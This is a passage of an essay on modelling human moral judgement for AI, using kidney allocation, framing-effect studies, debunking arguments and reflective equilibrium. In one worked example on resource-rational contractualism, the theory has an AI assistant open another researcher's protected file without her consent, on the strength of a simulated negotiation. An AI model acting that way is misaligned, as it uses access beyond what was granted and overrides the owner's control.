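*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar instability in a larger study. Over three to five sessions, 404 people changed their answers to repeated cases between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. Neural networks trained on one person's choices had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group of participants than for the most stable.

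The more stable participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for shortcuts, in which case a designer should trust their earlier answers. Or they may have been working out what they cared about, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues say the choices alone can't show which happened, so they want future surveys to ask people for their reasons too.

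Someone who thinks two patients have equally strong claims might also pick a different one each time without being inconsistent. A survey that forces a choice will record this as instability. A hospital could add a "no preference" option to the survey and draw lots between patients whose claims the public finds about equal. That would at least stop the program from treating a 53% majority as a firm moral view.

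### Reasoning that simple weights miss

In most of these models, a patient's score is a weighted sum of features, so each extra dependant or year of life adds a fixed amount. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty Americans about kidney allocation and found that many didn't reason this way.

Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise weighted a feature differently at different levels. One didn't want to weigh one child losing a parent against two children losing a parent, and considered only whether someone had dependants. Another looked at years of life first and considered dependants only if the years were close. Some thought dependants mattered only if they were young. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six said they weren't confident in their judgements.

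A weighted sum can get a person's choice wrong. Suppose Rosa gives a patient 10 points for having any dependants and 1 point for each year of life gained. She chooses a patient with one dependant and 15 years to gain (25 points) over a patient with two dependants and 12 years to gain (22 points). A model that has to give every dependant the same weight might assign 5 points to each, as a compromise between the 10 points Rosa gives for the first dependant and the 0 she gives for the second. It would then score the patients 20 and 22 and choose the second patient instead.

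Most interviewees said that assigning weights was close to what they did, although they couldn't say what the weights were. The weighted sum is therefore a reasonable first approximation. But one participant worried that an AI might rank priorities differently because "they don't think like me", and a model that reproduces her choices by a different method wouldn't remove that worry.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep the readable weights while allowing for this kind of reasoning. Its model first learns how each person edits each feature, for example by ignoring it, applying a threshold, or counting it only when another feature has a certain value. Then it adds up the results. For one participant in the data from Boerstler and colleagues, the fitted model gave a first dependant far more weight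 than a second, and counted years of life gained only if the patient had no dependants.

The new model predicted 90% of choices in each of the two kidney studies, and an ordinary weighted sum predicted 90% and 89%, so the participants' choices barely distinguish the two accounts of how they think. Better evidence for the new model comes from simulated decision-makers whose rules Cousins and colleagues wrote themselves. One of these gave patients a point for having dependants and another point for having waited more than six years, and the model recovered both thresholds. Designers need to see a threshold to correct it, so the more detailed model may be worth having even if it predicts no better.

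### Using a neural network to find the gaps

Interviews can help researchers discover what a simple model leaves out, and so can a neural network trained on enough data. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used about 15 million answers from the Moral Machine website, where people chose which group of pedestrians a self-driving car should kill if it can't avoid both. Their simple model gave each kind of character a value and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It predicted 75.6% of choices, while a neural network that could combine the same facts in any way that helped predicted 76.8%.

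The obvious way to improve the simple model is to look at the cases where it misses the data by the most. But each case has some random noise in it. If *y* is the share of people who chose an option in the survey, *f* the true share and *g* the model's prediction, then

average of (*y* − *g*)² = average of (*f* − *g*)² + *σ*²,

where *σ*² is the size of the noise. With a great many cases, the largest misses are mostly flukes. The largest of all involved a car that could kill either four people or a dog and three cats. The simple model predicted that about 12% of participants would kill the people, and the data had 99%. In 44 similar dilemmas, the figure was between 11% and 26%, so the model was probably right and the data wrong.

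Agrawal and colleagues instead compared the simple model with the neural network. The network was trained on millions of answers, including answers to many similar dilemmas, so one strange result was less likely to distort its predictions. The network predicted 17% for the dilemma with the cats, so that case dropped off the list of problems. In the cases at the top of the new list, a person was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. The simple model added its two penalties together and predicted that most participants would let the car hit the person, but most saved the person.

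The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals, then repeated the process. After four rounds, the simple model also predicted 76.8% of choices, and people could still read every weight in it. The improvement was only 1.2 points, but it mattered because the simple model had been getting some life-and-death cases backwards. Little further improvement was possible. Because people disagree, even a model that knew the majority's answer to every dilemma in advance would have scored only 80.4%.

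This method needs a lot of data. With small samples, the network did worse than the simple models. In the kidney data that Cousins and colleagues used, which had a few hundred choices per person, a neural network was no more accurate than a weighted sum. Someone also has to look at the problem cases and think of a rule that fits them, and that rule may be wrong. Agrawal and colleagues guarded against this by testing three of their discoveries in new experiments.

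One of those discoveries was an exception to the rule about animals. The model had begun to overestimate how often people would save a criminal instead of an animal, so the researchers gave criminals a separate rule. In the new experiment, participants choosing between a person and a dog saved criminals between 11% and 28% less often than they saved other people. The exception made the model describe human judgement more accurately, but it is also one of the first things somebody correcting the model might want to remove.

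## Telling mistaken judgements from sound ones

Designers would need a reason to remove the special rule for criminals, preferably one that could persuade people who like the rule. They can check whether a judgement depends on ignorance, confusion or bias, and whether it changes with the wording or order of the cases. They can also check whether it comes from a process that responds to the wrong things, and whether the people affected would agree to it. All of these tests assume something about what is right. The first assumes the least, because most people already regard ignorance, confusion and bias as faults.

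### Errors by people's own standards

A kidney surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg that the hospital once woke him at 3 a.m. to choose which of his patients would get a kidney from a donor who had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to decide. He was still groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. He could see without a moral theory that he might choose badly.

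When opponents in a moral dispute accuse each other of ignorance or bias, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the best way to settle it is to predict what each side would judge without those faults. They take the idea from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in 1972 that Americans knew little about the death penalty and would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable" if they knew more. This claim is now called the Marshall hypothesis.

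Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe the hypothesis as confirmed, but they cite only one study, from 1976. It seems more likely to hold for some supporters of the death penalty than for others. Someone who supports it because he thinks it deters murder might change his mind if he saw evidence that it doesn't, but someone who thinks murderers deserve to die could accept the same evidence and still support it. Marshall's more lasting contribution is the method, which treats the judgements of a better-informed public as something researchers can investigate.

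The method is based on ideal observer theory, which Roderick Firth set out in 1951. An ideal observer is informed, rational and impartial. In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's rough version of the theory, people are justified in believing that an act is wrong if and only if ideal observers would disapprove of it and of other acts of the same kind. Because Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat this disapproval only as evidence, they can leave open whether an ideal observer would be a utilitarian, a Kantian or something else.

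The phrase "of the same kind" still needs a definition that specifies which features matter. It would be arbitrary for an observer to disapprove of killing a bald man while approving of killing a similar man with hair, but not to distinguish killing from hatred and killing in self-defence. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg start by asking the public which features matter.

### Building a model of an ideal observer

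Their method for the kidney case has six steps:

1. *Gather features.* Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators what should influence who gets a kidney, and what should not.
2. *Edit them.* Merge duplicates, clear up vague answers, and add features that ethicists consider relevant but participants may not have thought of.
3. *Retest the list.* Show it to new participants, who can add or remove features. Repeat if necessary. This sorts the features into relevant, irrelevant and controversial ones.
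4. *Pose conflicts.* Describe two patients, one favoured by some features and the other by the rest, and ask who should get the kidney. People are better at naming relevant features than at reporting how much weight they give them, so the weights have to come from their choices. Participants can also choose to flip a coin.
5. *Fit a model.* Use machine learning to find which features drive each person's choices and how they interact, then test the model on new cases.
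6. *Idealise it.* Predict what the same people would choose if they were informed, unconfused and unbiased.

In early surveys, nearly everyone agreed that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should count, and that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. Participants disagreed about criminal records, mental health and dependants. A survey can't show that these answers are right, but it keeps the researchers from imposing their own list.

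The last step is to correct the model of human judgement. To measure the effect of ignorance, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest giving different participants one of four levels of information about an issue, from none to a lot. Suppose 80% of participants favour a patient who has never had cancer over one in remission, but only 60% do when told that this cancer hardly ever returns. A model trained on the judgements of those who weren't told should then give the cancer less weight, until it predicts 60%. The correction relies on people's own standards only if they agree that the new information is relevant.

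Confusion is harder to measure. Researchers could describe patients by three, six or nine features and see whether the weights change. But a change may be reasonable. Having five children might count in a patient's favour until another feature reveals a conviction for child abuse. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that confusion may be hard to distinguish from such sensitivity to context, and that they haven't tested all their suggestions.

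Checking the result is difficult too, because there are no ideal observers to survey. Researchers can compare the model's predictions with the choices of well-informed people, but must then extrapolate to ideal observers. They also have to choose which facts to give people. A film about life on dialysis would inform them, but it would probably also make them favour patients who resembled the one in the film.

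A related proposal keeps more of each person's own outlook. In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu describe an AI adviser that is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, like Firth's observer, but takes account of the user's own principles and values. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would similarly train a model on the surgeon's past choices. If it disagreed with him at 3 a.m., he would have a reason to think again or ask for help. This is a sensible way to help someone with decent values, but it might only make someone with terrible values better at acting on them.

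### When a postcode stands in for race

The easiest way to remove a bias is to hide the feature that causes it. If participants and the model never learn a patient's race, they can't use it directly, but they can still use it indirectly through a proxy, a permitted feature that correlates with a forbidden one. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give postcode as an example.

Suppose a city has two districts with the same number of kidney patients, all of them black or white. In the north 80% are white, and in the south 80% are black. A program that considers postcodes gives kidneys to 50% of northern patients and 30% of southern ones. White patients then have a 46% chance of a kidney (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30%) and black patients a 34% chance, although the program has no data on race.

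Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would look for such gaps by comparing black and white patients who are otherwise alike, then adjust the program. The people checking it therefore need data on race, even though the program mustn't use race to choose between patients.

Whether a comparison reveals a gap depends on which patients count as "otherwise alike". The rule that favours healthier patients, and so disadvantages poorer ones, treats rich and poor patients in equally good health identically, so comparing them would reveal no gap. The gap appears only when we compare all rich patients with all poor ones. Waiting time raises a similar problem, since some patients join the list late because they had worse doctors. Statistics can show who loses under a rule, but deciding whether the loss is a bias requires a moral judgement about whether health should still count when poverty has damaged it.

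### Judgements that change with wording and order

Checking for inconsistency seems to be a way to find mistaken judgements with hardly any moral assumptions. In the disease experiment, people's judgements reversed because of how the case was presented, which psychologists call a framing effect. We can recognise this as a mistake without appealing to moral theory.

One might hope that experts do better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The participants read about a disease or a nuclear accident and chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. These are the results for the first disaster each person read about:

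| | Chose the gamble: "die" wording | Chose the gamble: "saved" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% |

The gap was slightly larger for philosophers, though the difference could easily be chance.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also varied the order of trolley cases. Each participant judged Switch and either Push (a version of Footbridge) or Drop (in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops a person into the trolley's path). On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), Switch averaged 3.2 when people saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. Among those who judged Push, 24% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 45% did when Push came first. Among those who judged Drop, the figures were 46% and 70%.

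Half of the participants were told to reflect, consider other ways of describing each case, and wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. They took roughly twice as long as the others, but order and wording affected them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or said they already had stable opinions about them, did no better. Among ethics specialists, 26% rated both trolley cases the same when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. This shift was larger than the one among other philosophers, but there were only 99 specialists, so the difference may not mean much.

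General principles may be somewhat steadier than verdicts on cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. The later study didn't find this for the doctrine of double effect. 59% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing Switch first, and 62% after seeing Switch second. But the choice of cases did affect their answers about another principle. Of the philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% said it was morally better to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way than impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. This matters for the kidney method because its first steps ask people for general opinions about what is relevant.

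Some researchers deny that the two wordings of the disease case are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean that *at least* 200 will be, which would make the certain programme better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same words should then have the same effect whenever people read them. But answers to the second disaster moved towards those that other people gave under the opposite wording. Experts on framing would also presumably know that the numbers are exact.

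It is still unclear how far the disease case represents moral judgement in general. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total. When different people read the positive and negative wordings, the average difference between them was 0.50 standard deviations, so the average person under one wording was further towards one option than about 69% of people under the other. Journals seem to have published too few small studies with weak results, and adjusting for this reduced the difference to 0.22, which corresponds to about 59%. Around 85% of the estimates came from the disease case or a variation on it, so there is much less evidence about other kinds of moral judgement.

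Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, drew a more comforting conclusion from an earlier review. According to McDonald and colleagues, she inferred from the differences between groups that framing doesn't change about 80% of people's intuitions. But those differences can't show this. If 60% of one group approve of an act under one framing and 40% of another group approve under a second, the framing might change the minds of only 20% of people, or it might change everyone's, with 60% going from yes to no and 40% from no to yes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore gave the same people both versions, and argue that experiments on separate groups can't settle how reliable our judgements are.

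Finding an inconsistency doesn't show which judgement to keep. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest predicting what people would say if they had seen both wordings of a case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results make this less promising, because their participants each read one disaster in each wording, and the wording they read first still influenced their second answer. A designer who averaged the answers from both orders wouldn't necessarily get a correct judgement, because both sets of answers are distorted.

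The stability of a judgement can be a clue to whether it is sound, although prejudices can be very stable too. The order of the cases moved the average rating of Push by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.0 for Switch. The judgement about Push is therefore more stable, and a designer who had to revise one of the two might reasonably start with Switch.

### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument is an attempt to discredit a judgement by explaining where it came from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to finding that a scientific instrument is faulty. If a thermometer hangs above a radiator, we can ignore its reading without knowing the temperature of the room.

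The best-known examples concern Footbridge. Singer published an argument in 2005 that goes roughly like this:

1. For most of human history, people could kill each other only at close range, for instance by hitting, pushing or strangling.
2. Evolution therefore gave people a strong emotional reaction against violence at close range, but none against throwing a switch.
3. This is why people object to pushing the man in Footbridge but accept diverting the trolley in Switch.
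4. It makes no moral difference whether our distant ancestors could have killed in a particular way.
5. Therefore, the stronger reaction to Footbridge is no reason to think that pushing the man is worse.

Greene's argument is about the process in the mind rather than its history:

1. Typical deontological judgements come from automatic emotional reactions.
2. These reactions respond to features such as whether the agent uses bodily force.
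3. Bodily force makes no moral difference in itself.
4. Therefore, these judgements deserve less trust than utilitarian ones, which come from controlled reasoning.

In later work, Greene put more weight on familiarity. He argued that automatic reactions work well for problems that evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared people for, but that unfamiliar problems such as climate change call for deliberate reasoning.

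Bodily force seems to matter to people. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, Push averaged 5.3 on the scale of badness, Drop 4.5 and Switch 3.7. Push and Drop both use a person's death to save the five, and differ mainly in the push. So about half of the gap between Push and Switch seems to come from bodily contact. The other half may come from using someone as a means, which many deontologists consider important. Even if we accept Greene's premise about force, it gives us a reason to treat Push like Drop, but not to treat Drop like Switch.

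In 2009 the philosopher Selim Berker replied that the psychology contributes very little to these arguments. They depend on the premise that using bodily force, or killing in a way that was possible long ago, makes no moral difference. No brain scan or theory of evolution can establish that premise. People who accept it do so because it seems right when they think about it, so the argument against intuitions relies on an intuition. Once we accept the premise and know that people respond to force, it doesn't matter whether the response is emotional. Berker also pointed out that utilitarian judgements might be faulty because they fail to respond to things that do matter.

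Berker is right about the premise, but debunking can still be useful. People often don't know what influences their judgements, and psychologists can find out. If a surgeon learned that he favours tall patients, he would probably accept immediately that height is irrelevant and change his choices. The argument works there because nobody disputes the moral premise. It is much weaker against someone who thinks that pushing a man to his death is a worse way to treat him.

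Arguments from evolution can also discredit too many moral judgements. Evolution presumably explains why people think that pain is bad and that they should look after their children. Singer replies that we know through reason, not evolved emotion, that five deaths are worse than one. But his view also depends on the belief that death and suffering matter, which evolution could explain too.

### Shortcuts that people would agree to

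Greene distrusts quick moral reactions in unfamiliar situations. Resource-rational contractualism gives a more favourable account, in which rules and quick reactions often substitute for a negotiation that would take more time and effort. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, turn this theory of human psychology into a proposal for how AI systems should decide. A system would use a shortcut as long as it gave roughly the answer that informed parties would agree to, and would otherwise switch to a slower method.

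The contractualist standard is agreement rather than total welfare. Levine and colleagues illustrate the difference with promises. Someone who wanted only to maximise welfare would break a promise whenever others gained more than the person let down would lose. On the contractualist view, the promise holds unless the person who received it agrees to release the promiser, or would agree if asked.

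Levine, Franklin and colleagues express the choice between methods as a formula. A system should choose the method *m* with the highest expected value of

(Δ*u*<sub>1</sub> × Δ*u*<sub>2</sub> × … × Δ*u<sub>N</sub>*) − *C*.

Each Δ*u* is one person's gain, so the product is Nash's formula extended to all *N* people affected. *C* measures the resources the method uses, including computing time and the effort of asking people what they want.

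Suppose two researchers have a joint application due tonight, and one researcher's AI assistant needs a protected file belonging to the other, who can't be reached. The assistant can apply a rule against opening other people's files or simulate a negotiation. Each method's score is the product of the researchers' gains minus a deduction of 0.1 for applying the rule or 2 for simulating. The rule leads to a weak application, from which each researcher gains 1, so it scores 1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The simulation shows that the absent researcher would want the assistant to open the file. The researchers then gain 3 and 2, for a score of 3 × 2 − 2 = 4, so the assistant should simulate. If the file would hardly improve the application and she would refuse, simulating produces the same result as the rule and scores only 1 × 1 − 2 = −1.

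One problem with the formula is that its result depends on the unit of measurement. If we halve the unit, all the gains and costs double, but the product of two gains quadruples, so thinking looks more worthwhile even though the situation hasn't changed. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way of making the idea precise. Their practical advice doesn't depend on it, and is that a system should think harder when the situation is unusual or the stakes are high. *Resource rational moral judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) reports some evidence that people do this. As the stakes rose, people were more likely to replace a general rule with a more effortful method, while the results for language models were mixed.

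Levine, Franklin and colleagues tested the idea on language models with 240 cases that AI agents might meet. In the 120 easy cases, following the rule and simulating a negotiation led to the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, everyone involved would benefit from breaking the rule. Models told to follow rules wrote little and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most. Models told to choose a method first came in between, and simulated a negotiation mostly in the hard cases.

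The experiment provides evidence that models can adjust their effort, but much less evidence that the resulting judgements are right. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist ideal as the standard, so simulated negotiation was almost bound to do well if the models could carry it out.

That standard is itself open to question. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people about two outcomes that bargaining theory counts as rational. Over 80% judged one immoral, and "immoral" was the most common answer for the other. A designer could respond by replacing the Nash formula with Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection, as *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* does, or by replacing agreement with a different standard. Levine, Franklin and colleagues accept that a utilitarian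 could use shortcuts in the same way, to approximate the greatest total welfare. Their theory can explain when a shortcut is good enough only after somebody has decided what it should approximate.

### Patients who caused their own illness

Many people would rather give a kidney to a patient who isn't to blame for needing one. Most of Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's participants thought that smoking, drinking and drug abuse before diagnosis should count in deciding who gets a kidney, and drinking mattered a good deal in the kidney weights. The four tests give quite different results for this judgement.

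Giving participants the relevant facts would probably weaken their preference for the blameless patient. Some may have assumed that heavy drinkers do worse after a transplant, so researchers would need to tell them that both patients would live equally long. Researchers should also explain that doctors can rarely be certain that drinking caused a patient's illness, and describe what addiction does to self-control. I can't predict the size of the change without an experiment, but some people would surely still favour the blameless patient because they think people should bear the consequences of their choices, which isn't a factual error.

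The consistency test requires comparable cases, such as a patient who harmed himself by drinking and one who damaged his kidneys by running ultramarathons in extreme heat. Someone who holds the drinking against the first patient but not the running against the second must point to a relevant difference, penalise both patients, or penalise neither. The test permits all three responses, so it can be used to detect mere disapproval of drinkers but not to decide whether fault should matter.

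Some people judge that a kidney should go to a blameless patient rather than one who drank heavily for years. A debunker might argue that blame evolved because it discouraged people in small groups from taking advantage of one another, and that refusing someone a kidney can't undo years of drinking. This argument discredits the judgement only if fault matters solely as a deterrent. People who favour the blameless patient usually deny that, so the argument is unlikely to persuade them.

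Resource-rational contractualism gives the most surprising answer. Making people pay for their own carelessness is a good everyday rule, and most of us would agree to it for broken vases. But allocating a kidney is unusual and the stakes are very high, so this is where the theory recommends working out the bargain afresh. Let the two patients agree on a lottery in which the blameless one gets the kidney with probability *p*. If a kidney is worth *a* to him and *b* to the drinker, and neither gets it without an agreement, the product of their expected gains is

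*pa* × (1 − *p*)*b* = *ab* × *p*(1 − *p*).

This is highest when *p* is ½, whatever *a* and *b* are. The patients should toss a coin, regardless of who is at fault or even who would live longer.

The answer changes if everyone in the city bargains before knowing who will fall ill. They would probably want kidneys to go where they add the most years of life, and they might accept a small penalty for heavy drinking if it persuaded enough people to drink less. Lifelong teetotallers would push for a larger penalty. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to say who should take part in a bargain, and in this case the choice of participants determines whether fault counts at all.

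## Revising principles and judgements until they fit

A judgement can pass every test for ignorance, bias and inconsistency and still conflict with a principle that seems just as sound. A well-informed, impartial person might believe both that kidneys should go to the patients who will benefit most and that nobody should be denied a kidney because of poverty. If that person then learns that poorer patients benefit less on average, at least one belief has to change. Awad and colleagues propose resolving such conflicts through reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

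### Rawls and Daniels

The American philosopher John Rawls sketched the method in a 1951 paper and named it in *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. It starts from considered judgements, which people make when they are able to get the answer right, are in a fit state to do so, and want to. The surgeon who had to choose a patient at 3 a.m. probably met only the last condition, wanting to get the answer right. Considered judgements can also be general, such as "Religious persecution is unjust."

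Rawls also left out judgements that people make hesitantly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who still feels faintly drawn to equality and liberty. If he discards every judgement he is unsure of, he loses the ones that might have corrected the rest. Discarding people's less confident answers from a kidney survey could have the same effect.

The next step is to look for principles that explain the judgements and extend to new cases. Majority rule, for example, seems a fair way to make laws, but it would allow a majority to suppress a minority's religion. Rawls kept the judgement that people have a right to freedom of conscience and limited the principle, as Brophy (2025) recounts in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*. In his argument about the drowning child, Singer instead kept a principle and rejected a judgement that conflicted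 with it. Either may be revised because neither is beyond doubt. People often generalise principles from a few cases and make judgements out of habit. Rawls considered even the firmest convictions only "provisional fixed points".

People reach a *narrow* reflective equilibrium when they look only for principles that match what they already think, and make small repairs. The result is little more than a tidy description of their opinions. In 1979 Norman Daniels set out a *wide* version, in which people fit together their considered judgements, their principles, and background theories, such as those about human psychology and how societies work. They also consider rival principles and the arguments for and against each.

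A background theory helps justify a judgement only if it has some independent support. Suppose a hospital administrator thinks poor patients should rank lower for kidney transplants, and defends this with the theory that they neglect their new kidneys. If he believes the theory only because he already wants to rank them lower, it adds nothing to his case. Daniels therefore required background theories to rest partly on grounds other than the judgements they are supposed to support. Records of how long transplanted kidneys last in rich and poor patients would provide such grounds.

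### The computational version

Awad and colleagues keep this structure but replace each part with something that researchers can write down or measure:

| In philosophy | In the computational version |
|---|---|
| Principles stated in words | Principles written as logic, formulas or code |
| A person's considered judgements | Judgements collected from representative samples of experts and the public |
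| Thought experiments | Test cases, including toy examples, edge cases, real cases and simulations |
| A sense that the two sides fit | Chosen metrics, such as accuracy, bias and rates of different kinds of error |

The example of the rule that favours healthier patients shows how the loop between formalising and evaluating is meant to work. When researchers evaluate the rule, they find that it penalises poorer people. They might also find effects outside the hospital, since kidney failure can impair thinking and the patients the rule passes over may do worse when they apply for jobs. The researchers then return to formalising to repair the rule and to state a concern about poverty that was already implicit in people's judgements. After that, they test the new rule.

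Whether researchers notice the conflict can depend on the metric they use. Suppose they compare the health rule with the public's verdicts on 1,000 pairs of patients, and 100 of those pairs consist of a poor patient and a slightly healthier rich one. If the rule matches the public in 890 of the other 900 pairs but in only 40 of these 100, its overall accuracy is still 93%. Scoring the 100 pairs separately would show that the rule disagrees with the public on most of them.

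Researchers could repair this conflict in several ways. They could tell the program to ignore illnesses that don't affect how long a transplant lasts, or give poorer patients extra points. They could also keep the rule and conclude that the public is mistaken, because healthier patients get more years out of a kidney. The first option looks best because it preserves what made the rule attractive, but it won't help if the illnesses that come with poverty do shorten the life of a transplant. Awad and colleagues say only that researchers must abandon or modify "one or the other", after collective reflection and scientific work.

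Consistency is hard to achieve because repairing one part of a complex system can create a new conflict elsewhere, and nobody can check every possible input. People and AI systems also keep learning, so principles and judgements that fit this year may not fit the next.

### Putting a score on the fit

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into something a computer can run. Their model begins with a fixed list of sentences about a topic and a record of which sentences imply which others. A person's *commitments* are the sentences they accept. A *theory* is a consistent set of sentences chosen as principles, and everything that follows from them is its content. The model then scores each combination of theory and commitments:

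*Z* = *α*<sub>A</sub> × account + *α*<sub>S</sub> × systematicity + *α*<sub>F</sub> × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1. Each of the three qualities equals 1 − *x*², and *x* is different for each:

- For *account*, *x* measures how far the commitments and the theory's content differ. Each commitment that contradicts the theory or doesn't follow from it adds 1, each sentence that the theory implies but the person has no view on adds 0.3, and the total is divided by the number of sentences in the topic.
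- For *systematicity*, *x* is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory scores well if a few principles imply a lot.
- For *faithfulness*, *x* is the number of starting commitments that the person has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences in the topic. New commitments cost nothing.

The computer finds the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats until neither changes. The score never falls and there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, so the process always ends.

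Take four sentences about the kidney program:

- *Rule*: the healthier of two compatible patients should always get the kidney.
- *Survival*: a patient in good general health should come before one who would almost certainly die in surgery.
- *Poverty*: a patient whose health has suffered from poverty should come before a slightly healthier rich one.
- *Waiting*: a patient who has waited eight years should come before a slightly healthier one who joined the list last week.

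A committee starts out accepting Rule and three verdicts, Survival, Poverty and Waiting. Rule implies Survival but contradicts Poverty and Waiting, so the committee cannot consistently accept all four. If it keeps Rule, it has to reverse two verdicts, but one principle then accounts for all three cases. If it keeps the three verdicts, it has to reject only Rule, but it needs all three as principles because none of them follows from the others.

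In both outcomes the theory and the commitments match exactly, so account is 1. Keeping Rule gives a systematicity of 1 − (0/4)² = 1 and a faithfulness of 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75. Keeping the verdicts gives a systematicity of 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75 and a faithfulness of 1 − (1/4)² = 0.94. The committee's choice then depends on the weights:

| Outcome | Score if account, systematicity and faithfulness weigh 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 | Score if they weigh 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 |
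|---|---|---|
| Keep Rule, reverse Poverty and Waiting | **0.975** | 0.900 |
| Keep the three verdicts, reject Rule | 0.894 | **0.950** |

No other combination beats the winner in either column. The committee overrules its sympathy for the poor patient with the first set of weights and gives up the rule with the second, although it has learned nothing new about patients in between.

Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. On this model, whether they are right depends on how much weight faithfulness gets. Beisbart and colleagues leave open how to set the weights. The right ones might be part of the method, vary with the topic, or be up to the user, though in that last case the method provides rather little guidance. For a hospital, setting the weights is a moral choice, because a high weight on systematicity means overruling people's verdicts for the sake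 of a simpler rule. If two sets of weights produce the same best outcomes, so does every mixture of the two, so a committee could try a few extreme settings and see which of its conclusions hold under all of them.

The model's list of sentences is fixed from the start, which is a bigger limitation for engineering than for philosophy. The most promising repair to the health rule was to count only illnesses that affect the transplant, but that idea isn't among the four sentences, so the computer can't find it and a person has to think of it.

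### Judgements as noisy readings

The model also treats all commitments alike, although people hold some more firmly than others and have better grounds for some. A statistical approach starts from this difference. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, the philosopher Nick Beckstead compared moral theorising to fitting a curve to noisy data. Each intuition is like a reading from an imperfect instrument, and a principle is like a curve drawn through the readings. A curve that passes through every point also fits the errors, so a smoother curve that misses some points often predicts new ones better.

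Suppose a principle that has worked well elsewhere puts the strength of a patient's claim at 70 out of 100, with a typical error of 5. A survey about this patient's situation puts it at 40, with a typical error of 15. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the best estimate weights each figure by one over the square of its error. Since 1/25 is nine times 1/225, the estimate is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 67. If the survey were as precise as the principle, the estimate would be 55.

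This gives researchers a reason to revise judgements more than principles, or the reverse, which "one or the other" does not. They can estimate some of the error in people's judgements, for instance from how much the answers change with the order of the cases. A principle's reliability is harder to estimate, and much of the estimate would have to come from how well the principle fits other intuitions.

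The statistical view also differs from reflective equilibrium, in which people stop believing a judgement that conflicts with the principle they settle on, whereas a statistician keeps a data point that the fitted curve misses. For an engineering project, it seems wiser to keep the conflicting judgements in the data, because a later principle may explain them.

Curve fitting works well when errors are random but badly when they all go the same way. If everyone in the survey undervalues the same group of patients, asking more people makes the result more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

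### Whether the method tidies up prejudice

The philosopher Richard Brandt made a similar objection to reflective equilibrium in 1979. He saw no reason to think that people's initial confidence in their judgements makes those judgements credible. If the judgements aren't credible, making them fit together produces a coherent fiction.

Defenders reply that this applies mainly to the narrow version. In the wide version, psychology can show that a judgement depends on the wording of the question, and history or economics can undermine the assumptions behind a prejudice. Someone who starts with an unshakable commitment to killing people at random may still keep it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this person to a scientist with an unshakable belief in creationism. Following the procedure corrects neither of them, and few people would blame the scientific method for the scientist's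 belief.

Singer finds the wide version "close to vacuous", because it can treat any criticism of people's intuitions as another background theory. T. M. Scanlon largely accepts the charge but doesn't think it weakens the method much. The method still rules out declaring in advance that some class of judgements is beyond question or doesn't count.

The wide version answers Brandt well only if the background theories are better than the prejudices. Defenders of slavery had background theories about supposed differences between races, some of which passed for science. Daniels's requirement of independent support would have excluded these theories if people had applied it honestly, but those applying it would often have profited from slavery.

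Computational researchers face a more ordinary version of the problem. In the kidney example, they found the conflict because they had data on patients' incomes. Without these data, the health rule might have matched every judgement they measured, and they would have reached equilibrium without noticing the harm.

### Different starting points

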